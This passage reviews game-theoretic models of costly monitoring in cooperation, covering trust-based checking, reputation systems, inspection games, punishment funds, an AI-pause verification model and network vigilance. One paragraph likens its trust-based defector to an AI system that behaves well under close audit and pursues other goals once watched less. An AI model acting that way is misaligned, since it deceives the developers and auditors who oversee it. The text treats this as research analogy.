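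The calculation covers games with R = 1, P = 0, T between 0 and 2, and S between −1 and 1. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, these include two milder games. In the Snowdrift game, where T > 1 and S > 0, the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, where T < 1 and S < 0, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, so the only difficulty is getting both players to cooperate at once.

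When monitoring is free, tit-for-tat is common in all three games and raises cooperation in each. At a monitoring cost of ε = 0.25, it becomes much rarer in every game and almost vanishes from many Stag Hunts. Cooperation falls less in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because most cooperators in the Stag Hunt are unconditional and incur no monitoring cost. They need tit-for-tat only to get established. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, nearly all cooperation comes from tit-for-tat players.

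The published results are maps and curves, but the formulas give exact shares for a particular game. With T = 2, S = −1 and 50 rounds, the population spends 67% of its time with tit-for-tat and 27% with unconditional defection if monitoring is free. If monitoring costs 0.25, it spends 26% with tit-for-tat and 67% with unconditional defection. Defection becomes the usual state even though this cost is far too small for a lone defector to profit among tit-for-tat players.

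### Trust as reduced monitoring

An agent can lower its monitoring costs and keep most of the protection by checking a partner less often once that partner has proved reliable. Han and colleagues model trust as this decision to monitor less. Their trust-based cooperator starts by playing tit-for-tat and watching every round. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a threshold θ, the agent cooperates every round and checks the partner's move only with probability p. If a check reveals a defection, the agent returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

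Between two such players the average monitoring cost per round is

ε[θ + p(n − θ)]/n.

With a threshold of 3, p = 0.25 and 50 rounds, each player expects to watch 14.75 rounds, which lowers the average cost per round from 0.25 to about 0.074.

Because a partner might cooperate only while it is being watched, Han and colleagues add a trust-based defector, which cooperates until the threshold and then defects in every round. Against a trust-based cooperator with p = 0.25, it can defect for about four rounds before it is caught. The next table compares how well populations of different cooperators resist each invader, for R = 1, S = −1, P = 0, ε = 0.25, θ = 3 and n = 50. The last column gives the chance that a single unconditional cooperator takes over.

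| Population | Monitoring cost per round | Critical temptation, unconditional defectors | Critical temptation, trust-based defectors | Unconditional cooperator takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.250 | 37.5 | 35.3 | 2.7% |
| Trust-based, p = 0.25 | 0.074 | 46.3 | 11.0 | 1.4% |
| Trust-based, p = 0.04 | 0.024 | 48.8 | 2.2 | 1.1% |
| Trust-based, p = 0 | 0.015 | 49.3 | 1.0 | 1.1% |

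Checking less often saves money and leaves less room for unconditional cooperators, but it greatly lowers the temptation the population can withstand when trust-based defectors are present. If the cooperators never check, the critical temptation is 1, the same as in a game without monitoring.

A trust-based defector gains about T/p before it is caught, where p is the probability of checking, while the cooperators around it earn about nR over the n rounds of the game. To deter defection, p therefore has to be at least roughly T/(nR), so the monitoring cost depends mostly on how long the game lasts. For T = 2, the minimum p is 4% in a game of 50 rounds. In a game of 500 rounds it would be 0.4%, and the average monitoring cost would be close to zero.

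The formulas in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, applied to the game with T = 2 and S = −1, show how trust affects the whole population. Each column gives the share of time spent with each strategy at a monitoring cost of 0.25.

| Strategy | No trust-based strategies | Trust-based, p = 0.25 | Trust-based, p = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 7% | 5% | 3% |
| Unconditional defector | 67% | 27% | 28% |
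| Tit-for-tat | 26% | 12% | 13% |
| Trust-based cooperator | – | 40% | 25% |
| Trust-based defector | – | 17% | 31% |
| All three kinds of cooperator | 33% | 57% | 41% |

Trust-based strategies raise cooperation substantially here, although one of the two serves only to exploit the other. The gain is much smaller with p = 0.04. At T = 2, trust-based defectors earn slightly less than cooperators while they are rare, but the difference is so small that they often spread by chance. They earn more once they are common.

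Trust-based strategies increase cooperation most in games where the temptation to defect is high. They add little in the Stag Hunt, where unconditional cooperators do well without any monitoring. Lowering p from 0.25 to 0.04 reduces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but increases it in the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt.

Han and colleagues found that the best checking probability in the Prisoner's Dilemma is intermediate, unless monitoring has no cost, in which case it is best to check every round. If the monitoring cost is low and the cooperators rarely check, trust-based strategies reduce cooperation, because tit-for-tat alone would have kept defectors out. When Han and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by 0.1, making the monitoring cost 2.5 times the reward for mutual cooperation, unconditional defection prevailed. When they multiplied the payoffs by 1,000 in games of 20 rounds,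 trust-based defectors prevailed, because even a few rounds of exploitation were then worth a lot. Trust-based cooperators recovered in longer games.

### Mistakes, and what the trust model leaves out

Watching every round has another drawback when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting. Each then averages (T + S)/2 per round, which is 0.5 instead of 1 in the example above. A trust-based cooperator overlooks any mistake made in a round it does not check, which is three out of four mistakes on average when p = 0.25.

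In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, mistakes make trust-based cooperators less common and unconditional defectors more common. Even so, at error rates up to 10%, trust-based strategies raise cooperation at least as much as they do without mistakes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they raise it most when players make mistakes in 2% or 3% of their moves. In the Stag Hunt, they raise it only if players make some mistakes.

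Some of the model's assumptions favour trust and others count against it. A trust-based defector knows exactly when its partner will stop watching, which Han and colleagues describe as the worst case for the cooperator. But the deceivers are simple and cannot defect only occasionally. Lost trust never returns, and the threshold and p are fixed, so the model cannot show whether agents would evolve the checking probability that sustains cooperation. This gap is serious because a trust-based cooperator that checks less than the others earns slightly more, so p would tend to fall until trust-based defectors could profit.

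*Disentangling trust from cooperation* also applies the model to AI. Its trust-based defector corresponds to an AI system that behaves well while developers or auditors watch it closely, then pursues other goals once they watch less closely. The monitoring cost corresponds to the cost of the audit.

### Equilibrium results on costly observation

Economists studying the same problem have asked whether rational players could sustain cooperation in some equilibrium, not whether a population would learn to do so. When monitoring is free, the classic answer is the folk theorem, which states roughly that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on her. Patience here means the discount factor δ, the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. A δ of 0.98 has the same effect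 as a 98% chance of another round, which gives 50 rounds on average.

Ben-Porath and Kahneman (2003), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Costly Monitoring*, proved that the folk theorem still holds when perfect monitoring is possible but costly, if players can make public announcements. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004; journal version 2008), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, proved it without announcements, for any finite observation cost. Players need only some free, noisy sign of what the others did.

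Cooperation is hard to sustain when nobody can see who is watching. Suppose players agree to cooperate until someone defects and then to defect forever. If everyone is certain that the others will cooperate, watching lowers a player's payoff and reveals nothing new, so nobody watches and a defection goes unnoticed. Players therefore have to be slightly unpredictable, and what they learn by watching has to affect their best next move.

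The construction by Miyagawa and colleagues meets both requirements, in outline as follows.

1. In ordinary rounds, each player cooperates but defects with a small probability. A public lottery occasionally tells everyone to watch.
2. If the watch reveals a defection, the lottery may start a punishment phase. The chance of this is just high enough to cancel what the defector gained. With R = 1, T = 2, P = 0 and δ = 0.98, a defection would have to lead to punishment about 2% of the time.
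3. Otherwise the lottery picks a player to examine. This player has to choose one of two actions, and the right one depends on what another player did in the round of the watch. Someone who did not watch has to guess.
4. A referee sees a noisy sign of the answer and reports on it through its own next action. A favourable report gives the examined player slightly better terms in the next phase of ordinary rounds.

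When players rarely watch each other, ordinary phases last a long time, so a small improvement in terms can outweigh any given monitoring cost. Rare watching also keeps the average cost per round close to zero. The size of ε therefore affects only how patient the players have to be, much as the trust-based cooperators can check less often in longer games.

These theorems show that cooperation can be an equilibrium even when the monitoring cost is high, but they do not establish whether it would ever arise. Universal defection is also an equilibrium. To cooperate, the players have to share a lottery and follow an elaborate plan, and the theorems do not show how a population would arrive at one.

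Such an equilibrium might also not survive imitation. Players mix cooperation with occasional defection only because both actions yield the same payoff. A mutant who always cooperates in ordinary rounds would therefore earn as much as everyone else and could spread by chance. As such mutants became common, watching would reveal less, and agents who skipped it would save ε at little risk.

### Reputation as a shared good

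Many agents rarely meet the same partner twice, but they can still cooperate if they know how a partner has treated others, which theorists call indirect reciprocity. As in Sasaki and Uchida's model, agents meet in random pairs, and the donor in each pair can give the other agent help worth v at a cost c. Discriminators help recipients with a good reputation and refuse the rest.

Reputations are easier to share than the monitoring of a single partner, because anyone can copy information once someone has gathered it. This makes the information a public good, and agents are tempted to leave the gathering to others. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, divide discriminators into those who pay ε for the system that assesses reputations and those who use it without paying. By the dominance argument, the payers die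 out, and the system and cooperation collapse with them. Sasaki and colleagues credit Suzuki and Kimura (2013) with the first version of this argument for reputations.

Their remedy is to collect the payment before each round and give anyone who does not pay a bad name, so that discriminators refuse to help them. A population of payers is then stable if

ε < (v − c)(1 − e)/(1 + e),

where e is the probability that an intended act of help fails. With v = 1.5, c = 1 and e = 1%, the limit is 0.49, which is nearly the whole net gain from an act of help. At a cost of 0.3, payers take over from about 61.5% of all possible starting mixtures. As with a punishment fund, the solution depends on a reliable list of who paid. It also has a familiar gap: agents who pay but still help evaders earn the same as other payers when everyone pays, so they can spread by chance.

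*Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) models specialists who gather the information instead. Two monitors observe a share of interactions at their own expense and sell reputations to conditional cooperators for a fee. When a monitor has not observed a player, it makes up a rating at no cost. Clients vote for the monitor that serves them better, and the less popular one soon copies the other's fee and rate of observation.

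Whether this works depends on the rule for assigning reputations. Under the simplest rule, any refusal to help earns a bad reputation, even a refusal to help a cheat. Monitoring then harms the conditional cooperators and dies out. Two other rules, MILD and STERN, do not penalize refusing to help a cheat, and can sustain cooperation. They differ on helping a player with a bad reputation, which earns a good reputation under MILD and a bad one under STERN.

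Under both rules, monitoring can grow from nothing if enough agents are conditional cooperators at the start. In an example where help was worth ten times its cost, a starting share of 30% was too low and 50% was enough. Clients also have to change their vote faster than they change their own behaviour, or they give up on conditional cooperation before competition forces the monitors to improve.

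When observation costs more, monitors using the MILD rule observe less, and cooperation then requires help to be worth more relative to its cost. Monitors using the STERN rule keep observing nearly everything, and that requirement does not change. This is probably because clients get more for their fee under STERN. Under MILD, a client's only advantage over an unconditional cooperator is that it does not waste help on players with bad reputations. If a tenth of players have one, the fee can be at most about a tenth of the cost of helping. Under STERN, the information also protects the client's own good reputation, which is worth more. However, there is less cooperation under STERN, because the two monitors sometimes disagree about a player and each disagreement leads to others.

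### Saving on information, and when to punish

How much information a reputation system needs depends on what happens to a player's reputation when an action goes unobserved. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, Kim and Murase (2025) show that if the player keeps its old reputation, observing fewer actions does not change the conditions for cooperation. Each action is less likely to affect a player's reputation, but the reputation lasts proportionately longer and so matters more. A system that observed a tenth of all actions could therefore work as well as one that observed them all. This holds only if players stay long enough to recover from a bad reputation and all agree on who has one.

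If reputations lapse instead, so that a donor can identify a recipient's reputation only with probability q, cooperation requires qv > c. With v = 2 and c = 1, donors must know more than half of recipients' reputations. They can manage with less information if they fine players with bad reputations instead of merely refusing them help. The condition then becomes q(v + β) > max(c, γ), so with a fine β of 2 and a punishment cost γ of 0.5, knowing more than a quarter of reputations is enough. Donors end up imposing almost no fines, because they treat unknown players as good and hardly anybody has a bad reputation.

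Punishment does much worse when the information is wrong rather than missing. In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) let the population assign the wrong reputation with probability (1 − q)/2, so that q = 1 means perfect accuracy and q = 0 means random labels. With the same values as above, refusing help is enough to sustain cooperation if q is above 1/2, and it gives the highest average payoff. Fines keep cooperation stable down to q = 1/4, but below q = 1/2 they leave the population better off than universal defection only if q is above 3/7. Raising the fine to 2.5 removes the range between 3/7 and 1/2, because many of those fined have done nothing wrong.

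Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, replies that errors are often lopsided in practice, since defectors try to pass for cooperators. He adds a probability that observers recognise a defection. If reputations are otherwise accurate, fines of 2 sustain cooperation as long as observers recognise more than a quarter of defections. The average payoff is then close to the full v − c = 1, compared with about 0.04 in the model of Ohtsuki and colleagues with q = 0.45. Heavier fines can therefore make up for defections that observers miss to save effort, but they make matters worse if observers save effort by judging carelessly.

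## Theory of separate inspectors and enforcement funds

Many communities leave monitoring to specialists, such as forest guards or ticket inspectors, or collect money for enforcement before anyone has cheated. Inspectors do not play the game they monitor, so plain cooperators cannot displace them by earning slightly more in it. The monitoring cost instead affects whether inspecting is worth the inspectors' time.

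### The inspection game

The standard model, which the political scientist George Tsebelis popularized in 1989, has citizens and inspectors. A citizen either obeys a rule and earns 0, or breaks it and gains g, which corresponds to T − R in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An inspector either does nothing or inspects at a cost ε. An inspector who catches an offender earns a reward h, and the offender loses a fine β. The fine is larger than g, and the reward is larger than ε.

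| Payoffs (citizen, inspector) | Inspector inspects | Inspector does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen offends | g − β, h − ε | g, 0 |
| Citizen obeys | 0, −ε | 0, 0 |

If all citizens obey, inspecting costs ε and catches nobody, so inspectors stop. Offending then earns g without risk, and citizens start to offend. Once many citizens offend, inspecting becomes profitable again, so inspectors return and citizens go back to obeying.

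The only balance is a mixture in which neither group gains by changing. Inspectors are indifferent when the offence rate times h equals ε, and citizens are indifferent when the inspection rate times β equals g. Therefore

offence rate = ε/h, and inspection rate = g/β.

Each group's behaviour depends on the other group's payoffs. The next table shows the effects of changing the gain, the fine or the monitoring cost when the reward is h = 4.

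| Gain g | Fine β | Monitoring cost ε | Offence rate | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 4 | 20 | 1 | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 40% |

As long as the fine exceeds the gain from offending, doubling the gain doubles the amount of inspection and doubling the fine halves it. Neither changes the offence rate, which depends only on the inspector's cost and reward. If the fine does not exceed the gain, offending is worthwhile even under constant inspection, and everyone offends.

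Any positive monitoring cost therefore rules out full compliance, and the critical temptation is 1 however heavy the fine. In the one-shot model where the players themselves are monitors, cooperation could withstand a higher temptation, up to R + β − ε. However, the share of citizens who offend grows smoothly with the monitoring cost. If inspecting costs a hundredth of the reward for a catch, one citizen in a hundred offends.

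The fine is irrelevant to the offence rate only if the inspectors' reward is separate from it. If inspectors keep the fines they collect, h equals β and the offence rate is ε/β, which is 10% in the first row and 5% in the third. The result also depends on inspectors deciding each time whether to inspect. An authority that could commit to inspecting slightly more than 40% of the time would deter every offence in the first row, but its inspectors would never catch anyone, so a reward for catches would give them no reason to keep working.

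### What chance does to the inspection game

When both groups learn by imitation, they circle around the balance instead of settling at it. In a very large population, the offence rate still averages ε/h over a full cycle, but it can swing widely. With very few inspectors, a cost of 1 and a reward of 4, a population that starts with half its citizens offending moves between 8% and 50%.

In small populations, chance can eliminate a strategy altogether. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copy members of their own group with higher payoffs. Offending almost always died out when the fine was either far above or only slightly above the gain from offending. Offenders were most likely to take over at fines in between.

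Very heavy fines and light fines both eliminate offenders, but in different ways. With a very heavy fine, the cycle passes so close to zero offenders that chance removes the last of them. With a light fine, the cycle passes close to universal inspection. Once no idle inspector is left to copy, all inspectors keep inspecting and offenders disappear.

If inspectors are very rare compared with citizens, they change their behaviour much faster than citizens do. The outcome then depends on whether the offence rate starts above or below ε/h, not on the fine or the gain. If it starts above, inspecting is worthwhile, so all inspectors soon inspect and offending dies out. If it starts below, all inspectors soon stop and offenders take over, so a community that starts with little crime can end up with more crime than one that starts with a lot.

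These results restore a role for the fine, but they do not show that full compliance is stable. The model has no mutation, so a lost strategy never returns. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that each of the four uniform end states can be invaded. For example, when everyone obeys and every inspector inspects, an inspector who stops inspecting saves ε, and others would copy it. With occasional mutations, the cycle would start again.

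The benefit of heavy fines also depends partly on the modelling choice to set the probability of copying equal to the payoff difference divided by the largest possible difference in either group. With a gain of 4 and a reward of 4, raising the fine from 10 to 100 makes inspectors copy one another 16 times more slowly, although their own payoffs do not change. It is not obvious why real inspectors would slow down.

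### Farmers who guard their own water

Some monitors need no outside reward because the offence would hurt them. In *Irrigation Institutions and the Games Irrigators Play* (1991), the biologist Franz Weissing and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom modelled farmers who share a canal without hiring guards. The farmers take turns drawing water. The farmer whose turn it is can steal by taking more than the allotted amount, and those waiting can watch at a cost.

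The simplest version has one farmer drawing water and one waiting. Let a theft cost the waiting farmer ℓ, and let watching reveal it, and recover the water, with probability α. Watching is worth its cost only if theft is common enough, so the stealing rate settles at

ε/(αℓ).

If watching always works, costs 1 and protects water worth 4, farmers steal in 25% of turns. If watching reveals only half of all thefts, they steal in 50%. As in the inspection game, theft cannot disappear while watching costs anything, because farmers would stop watching if nobody stole. But the cost may be very low, since a farmer waiting at the sluice for his turn gives up little by watching his neighbour. At a cost of 0.1, farmers steal in only 2.5% of turns if watching always works.

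Having more farmers at the canal makes things worse, because each can leave the watching to the others. Suppose that every theft costs each waiting farmer ℓ, that one discovery restores the water to all of them, and that the thief pays one fine. With N farmers, the stealing rate is then

ε/[αℓ(1 − g/β)^((N − 2)/(N − 1))].

The new term is the chance that no other waiting farmer would have caught the thief. The following rates are for ε = 1, α = 1, ℓ = 4 and a fine of 10.

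| Farmers | Stealing rate, gain of 4 | Stealing rate, gain of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 32% | 56% |
| 5 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 39% | 100% |

Temptation now raises the offence rate, unlike in the game with one inspector. A higher gain from offending requires more watching, but each farmer benefits less from watching when the others watch more. Making one person, such as the next farmer in line, responsible for watching each turn would restore the 25% rate.

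### Guards paid by a tax

Communities can also use a tax to pay guards. In *Guards vs Vigilantes*, Breen and Tavoni compare this with a system in which some users, called vigilantes, do the punishing themselves. In both models, people share a resource such as a fishery or forest, and some take too much. Vigilantes harvest with restraint, fine each over-user β and bear a cost γ for each fine. Guards fine over-users in the same way but do not harvest, and instead share a tax on everyone else's income.

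In either model, a state without over-users is stable if the fines on a single over-user exceed the extra profit from taking too much. If that profit is 0.5 and the fines would total 2 in a population made up entirely of enforcers, vigilantes must make up more than 25% of the population. Guards can be a smaller share, because the tax also takes part of the over-user's extra profit. Their share settles at the tax rate t, where a guard and a taxed user earn the same. Deterrence therefore requires 2t > 0.5(1 − t), so the tax must exceed 20%.

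The self-enforced system therefore needs the stricter conditions. Like other peer punishers, vigilantes can dwindle by chance when nobody over-uses the resource, and a monitoring cost would make them decline steadily. A shortage of guards corrects itself because each guard then gets a larger share of the tax and earns more than a user, which attracts new guards.

Guards can, however, stabilise an outcome that vigilantes cannot, in which everybody who harvests takes too much and the guards live off the tax. The guards fine the over-users, but not enough to make restraint pay. This happens when

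nβSe < (1 − t)G,

where nβSe is the total of fines on each over-user at the guards' share Se, with n here the number of people, and G is the extra profit before tax. Fining many over-users is expensive for guards, so fewer people want the job when over-use is common. As a result, the same tax can support both the good outcome and the bad one. The condition that Breen and Tavoni print has heavier fines favouring the bad outcome, but their payoff formulas imply the reverse, as above.

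Vigilantes cannot be part of such a state because over-users do not pay them. In a population of over-users and vigilantes, a user who shows restraint without punishing earns more than a vigilante, and the self-enforced system then collapses into over-use by everyone. Over-use by everyone is also stable under guards, but a community with guards can go on paying for enforcement that does not work.

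Two assumptions in Breen and Tavoni's model may make guards look better than they are. Everyone pays the tax, so there are no second-order free riders. The remaining users also work harder to replace the harvest that guards give up, so guarding costs the community nothing overall until users can work no harder. Beyond that point, average income is higher without guards. The model also lets the number of guards follow their pay, whereas real communities often decide how many to hire.

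### Funds that pay before anyone defects

An outside authority could avoid a standing cost by spending only when there is someone to punish. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025) models an institution whose punishment cost is proportional to the number of defectors, so it falls to zero at full cooperation, like the cost of peer punishment. The paper also derives the smallest fine that keeps a population cooperative for a chosen share of the time when mutations are rare. For the public goods game with r = 3.8, groups of five, 100 agents and a noise level of 0.5, the formula gives a total fine of about 0.29 on each defector for cooperation 99% of the time, slightly more than the 0.27 gain from defecting in a population of that size. But the model assumes that the institution always knows how many agents cooperate and gets this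 information at no cost.

Pool punishment has the opposite cost structure. Its fee is due even if nobody defects, so the fee acts as a monitoring cost ε. In *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, each player who pays the fee also contributes c to the public goods game, and each defector loses β for every payer in its group. A player gains c by defecting, because contributors get no share of their own contribution.

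If the fund fines only defectors, the dominance argument applies and payers die out. If it also fines contributors who do not pay, the three payoffs in a large population of payers are as follows.

- A payer earns (r − 1)c − ε.
- A contributor who does not pay earns (r − 1)c − β(N − 1).
- A defector earns rc − β(N − 1).

Payers resist non-paying contributors if β(N − 1) > ε, and they resist defectors if

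β(N − 1) > c + ε.

Meeting the second condition also satisfies the first. With the values that Sigmund and colleagues used, N = 5, c = 1 and β = ε = 0.7, the fines add up to 2.8 and the right-hand side is 1.7, so the fee could rise to 1.8 before defectors gained. As in the pairwise model, raising the fee by one unit lowers by one unit the gain from defecting that the population can withstand. The fee weakens cooperation because a defector avoids both the contribution and the fee but is fined only once for the two omissions. If the fund fined each omission separately, the fee would cancel out of the condition for contributing, as it did when monitors fined non-monitors.

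The stability of such a fund does not explain how it gets started. In a mixture of payers and defectors, payers earn more than defectors only if their share is above (c + ε)/[β(N − 1)], which is 61% with these values. If everyone has to play the game, the population ends up consisting only of defectors, even if the fund fines non-payers.

Letting agents stay out, here for a fixed income of σ = 1, solves the starting problem as it did for peer punishers. Once nonparticipants have displaced the defectors, a few payers can form small groups and earn 1.3 each. This requires

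(r − 1)c − ε > σ,

which limits the fee to 1 in the example, well below the 1.8 that deterrence allows. If mutations are rare and agents always copy whoever earns more, payers then make up the whole population in the long run. Without fines on non-payers, they make up only a seventh. Unlike the gradual decline estimated earlier for peer punishers who can opt out, this remedy fails abruptly once the fee is too high.

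When peer and pool punishers compete, the result depends on whether the fund fines those who don't pay into it. Without these fines, peer punishers make up about 95% of a population of 100, and pool punishers less than 1%. With them, pool punishers take over the whole population. Each member then earns 1.3 instead of the 2 that peer punishers earn among themselves, so the population gives up 35% of its income for a more stable system. Researchers have also studied this choice in lattice models and laboratory experiments. The theory does not specify who runs the fund or what would keep its managers honest.

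### The least and the most that monitoring can cost

A voluntary punishment fund has to deter defectors and leave its members better off than they would be without enforcement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives an explicit version of these conditions for two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. One country is ahead, and either could secretly break the pause.

Let R be a country's payoff when both pause, P when both race, and T when it advances and its rival does not respond. The countries choose a monitoring intensity m, the expected number of discoveries per month if there is a secret programme. Each pays ηm, where η is the cost of one unit of intensity. If one country cheats, the other has w months to discover the secret programme and restart its own. The cheater gets P if its rival discovers the programme in time and T otherwise.

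1. The chance of escaping discovery for w months is e^(−mw).
2. Cheating is not worthwhile if R is at least P + (T − P)e^(−mw). This means that m must be at least ln[(T − P)/(R − P)]/w.
3. Each country accepts the agreement only if R − ηm is at least P, so m can be at most (R − P)/η.

Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the lower limit on monitoring is no higher than the upper limit. In the worked example, T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1, η = 27 and w = 12 months, so monitoring must produce between 0.032 and 0.056 expected discoveries a month. At the lower limit, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64.

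The monitoring cost does not affect a country's decision to cheat, because both countries have already paid it. It also creates no second-order free riders, since a country that refuses to pay ends the agreement. Because the agreement fixes the intensity of inspection in advance, inspectors keep working even when they find nothing, whereas in the inspection game they would stop. The cost therefore limits cooperation only through the countries' willingness to pay it.

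Combining the two limits gives the critical temptation for an agreement that spends as much on monitoring as the parties will accept:

T = P + (R − P)e^((R − P)w/η).

In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks as the pause goes on, because computing power keeps growing and a secret programme started later would catch up faster. The table gives the critical temptation at three dates. In the example, an agreement works if the critical temptation is above 3.2.

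| Month of the pause | Months to respond | Monitoring at half the cost | Monitoring at the example's cost | Monitoring at double the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |

At the example's cost, the agreement can hold until month 18.9. Halving the cost extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

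Cheating can still be likely to succeed when both limits are met. At the lowest intensity that deters it, a secret programme would escape discovery 68% of the time. Countries are deterred only because the risk of ending up in a race outweighs the gain. Racing by both countries also remains an equilibrium, so cooperation is possible under these limits, but countries might not reach it.

The threat to restart must also be credible, meaning that a country which discovers cheating prefers a race to waiting. This depends on the payoffs, and Gan's are illustrative. When Gan replaced the example's risks with those of the AI scenario behind the model, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader at first preferred to wait. The threat became credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement could hold only from then until month 10.4. More evenly matched rivals have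 less time to respond. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for any agreement at the example's monitoring cost.

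## Simulations of vigilance on networks

In most of the models described so far, any agent can meet any other. Villagers, however, deal mostly with a few neighbours, who are also the people best placed to watch them. When agents play only with their neighbours, neighbouring cooperators can earn more than defectors who have run out of cooperators to exploit. Such models seldom have exact solutions, so researchers simulate agents playing and copying one another on a network for thousands of generations and then count the cooperators.

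Pereda (2016), in *Evolution of cooperation under social pressure in multiplex networks*, simulated populations in which watchers make defecting less attractive. The idea grew out of a simulation of the Yamana, hunter-fisher-gatherers of Tierra del Fuego. Santos, Pereda and colleagues (2015) report in *Effect of Resource Spatial Correlation and Hunter-Fisher-Gatherer Mobility on Social Cooperation* that Yamana who found a beached whale had to announce it with smoke signals so that others could share it. In the simulation, loose communities emerged that worked as a vigilance network and made it very costly to keep a whale secret. Families came across hidden whales while searching for their own, so watching had no extra cost.

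### How watching lowers temptation

In Pereda's model, agents play the simplified Prisoner's Dilemma, in which only the temptation b varies. Each agent either cooperates or defects, and is either vigilant or not. A vigilant agent watches all its neighbours.

1. Each agent's temptation adjusts to the number of neighbours watching it. If m of its k neighbours are vigilant, its temptation is T = R + (b − R)(1 − m/k).
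2. An agent becomes vigilant if the vigilant share of its neighbours, m/k, is above a threshold θ.
3. Each agent plays one game with every neighbour and adds up its payoffs.
4. Agents update their strategies by proportional imitation. The chance of copying a neighbour that earned more is the difference in payoffs, divided by b times the larger of the two agents' numbers of neighbours.

With 16 neighbours and b = 1.8, an agent's temptation is 1.8 if no neighbour watches, 1.4 if eight do, and 1 if all do. Vigilance therefore works like a fine of up to b − 1 per game, but with no punishment cost. Pereda bases the formula on field studies in which people cooperate more when others observe them, though not all of the studies agree.

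A vigilant cooperator keeps watching for as long as it cooperates and stops if it switches to defecting. In the journal version of the model, a defector can become vigilant again if enough of its neighbours are vigilant, while in Pereda's preprint defectors never watch.

### Results when watching is free

Pereda ran the model on two kinds of network with 1,000 agents and an average of 4 or 16 neighbours. In a random network, every pair of agents has the same chance of a link, so most agents have close to the average number of neighbours. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have many neighbours and most agents have few. Half the agents started as cooperators, and half of those were vigilant. Each run lasted at least 100,000 generations before Pereda measured cooperation, and the results are averages over at least 100 runs.

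Vigilance raised cooperation on both kinds of network and at both densities when the threshold θ was below 0.5. Above a critical point somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, the results were the same as without vigilance. Giving each agent its own random threshold between 0 and 1 produced the same results as setting every threshold to 0.5.

The effect was much stronger on scale-free networks. With an average of 4 neighbours, everyone cooperated at nearly all tested values of b (1 to 2) and the threshold θ (0 to 1). With an average of 16, everyone cooperated in about 70% of that range, at every θ when b was below 1.5 and at θ below 0.4 when b was higher.

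Hubs help cooperation even without vigilance. Masuda explains in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* that a hub plays many games and so earns a lot whatever its strategy, which leads its neighbours to copy it. A defecting hub soon has nobody left to exploit because its neighbours start defecting too, whereas a cooperating hub earns even more as its neighbours start cooperating.

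Pereda and Muller (2026), in *Long-range social pressure and the evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks*, ran a successor model 200 times on a scale-free network with an average of 16 neighbours, at b = 1.6 and θ = 0. More than 80% of agents ended up cooperating in 57.5% of runs, and fewer than 20% did in 41.5%, so almost no individual run ended near the average of around 60% cooperators. Runs that started with cooperating hubs tended towards cooperation, while cooperation collapsed in runs that started with defecting hubs.

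### Results when watching has a cost

Pereda tested a monitoring cost only on the scale-free network with an average of 16 neighbours, setting it at 0.25R, 0.5R or 0.75R per generation. As the cost rose, full cooperation broke down at a lower temptation. Where vigilance was not universal, a higher cost also reduced the number of cooperators. Pereda concludes that vigilance might be a double-edged sword, because at the two higher costs it promoted cooperation at some temptations and defection at others.

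Pereda and Muller later found two outcomes on this type of network. The cost may therefore have made more runs collapse, instead of lowering cooperation a little in every run.

Pereda also found that full cooperation broke down at the level of temptation where vigilance stopped being universal, and proposed using the share of vigilant agents as a predictor. This match follows partly from the model's rules. If defectors do not watch, vigilance can be universal only when everybody cooperates. When everybody cooperates and the threshold is low, vigilance spreads to everyone and nobody gives it up. The shares of cooperators and vigilant agents must therefore fall below 100% at about the same temptation, so the share of vigilant agents gives little advance warning.

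The match should fail at very high thresholds. With θ = 1, no agent can become vigilant, because the vigilant share of its neighbours cannot exceed 1, so vigilance never rises above its starting level of a quarter, even if everyone cooperates.

The coupling explains why the breakdown can be abrupt. Each new defector stops watching, which makes defection more tempting to its neighbours. More of them then gain by defecting, and they stop watching too.

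### Why the network has to do part of the work

Even universal vigilance lowers the temptation payoff only to R. In a well-mixed population, an agent then earns 1 from a cooperating partner and 0 from a defecting one, whether it cooperates or defects itself. Defection therefore pays the same as cooperation, and any monitoring cost borne only by the watchers would favour defectors. The one-shot condition T < R + β − ε gives the same result, because a fine of b − 1 reduces it to b < b − ε, which no positive cost satisfies.

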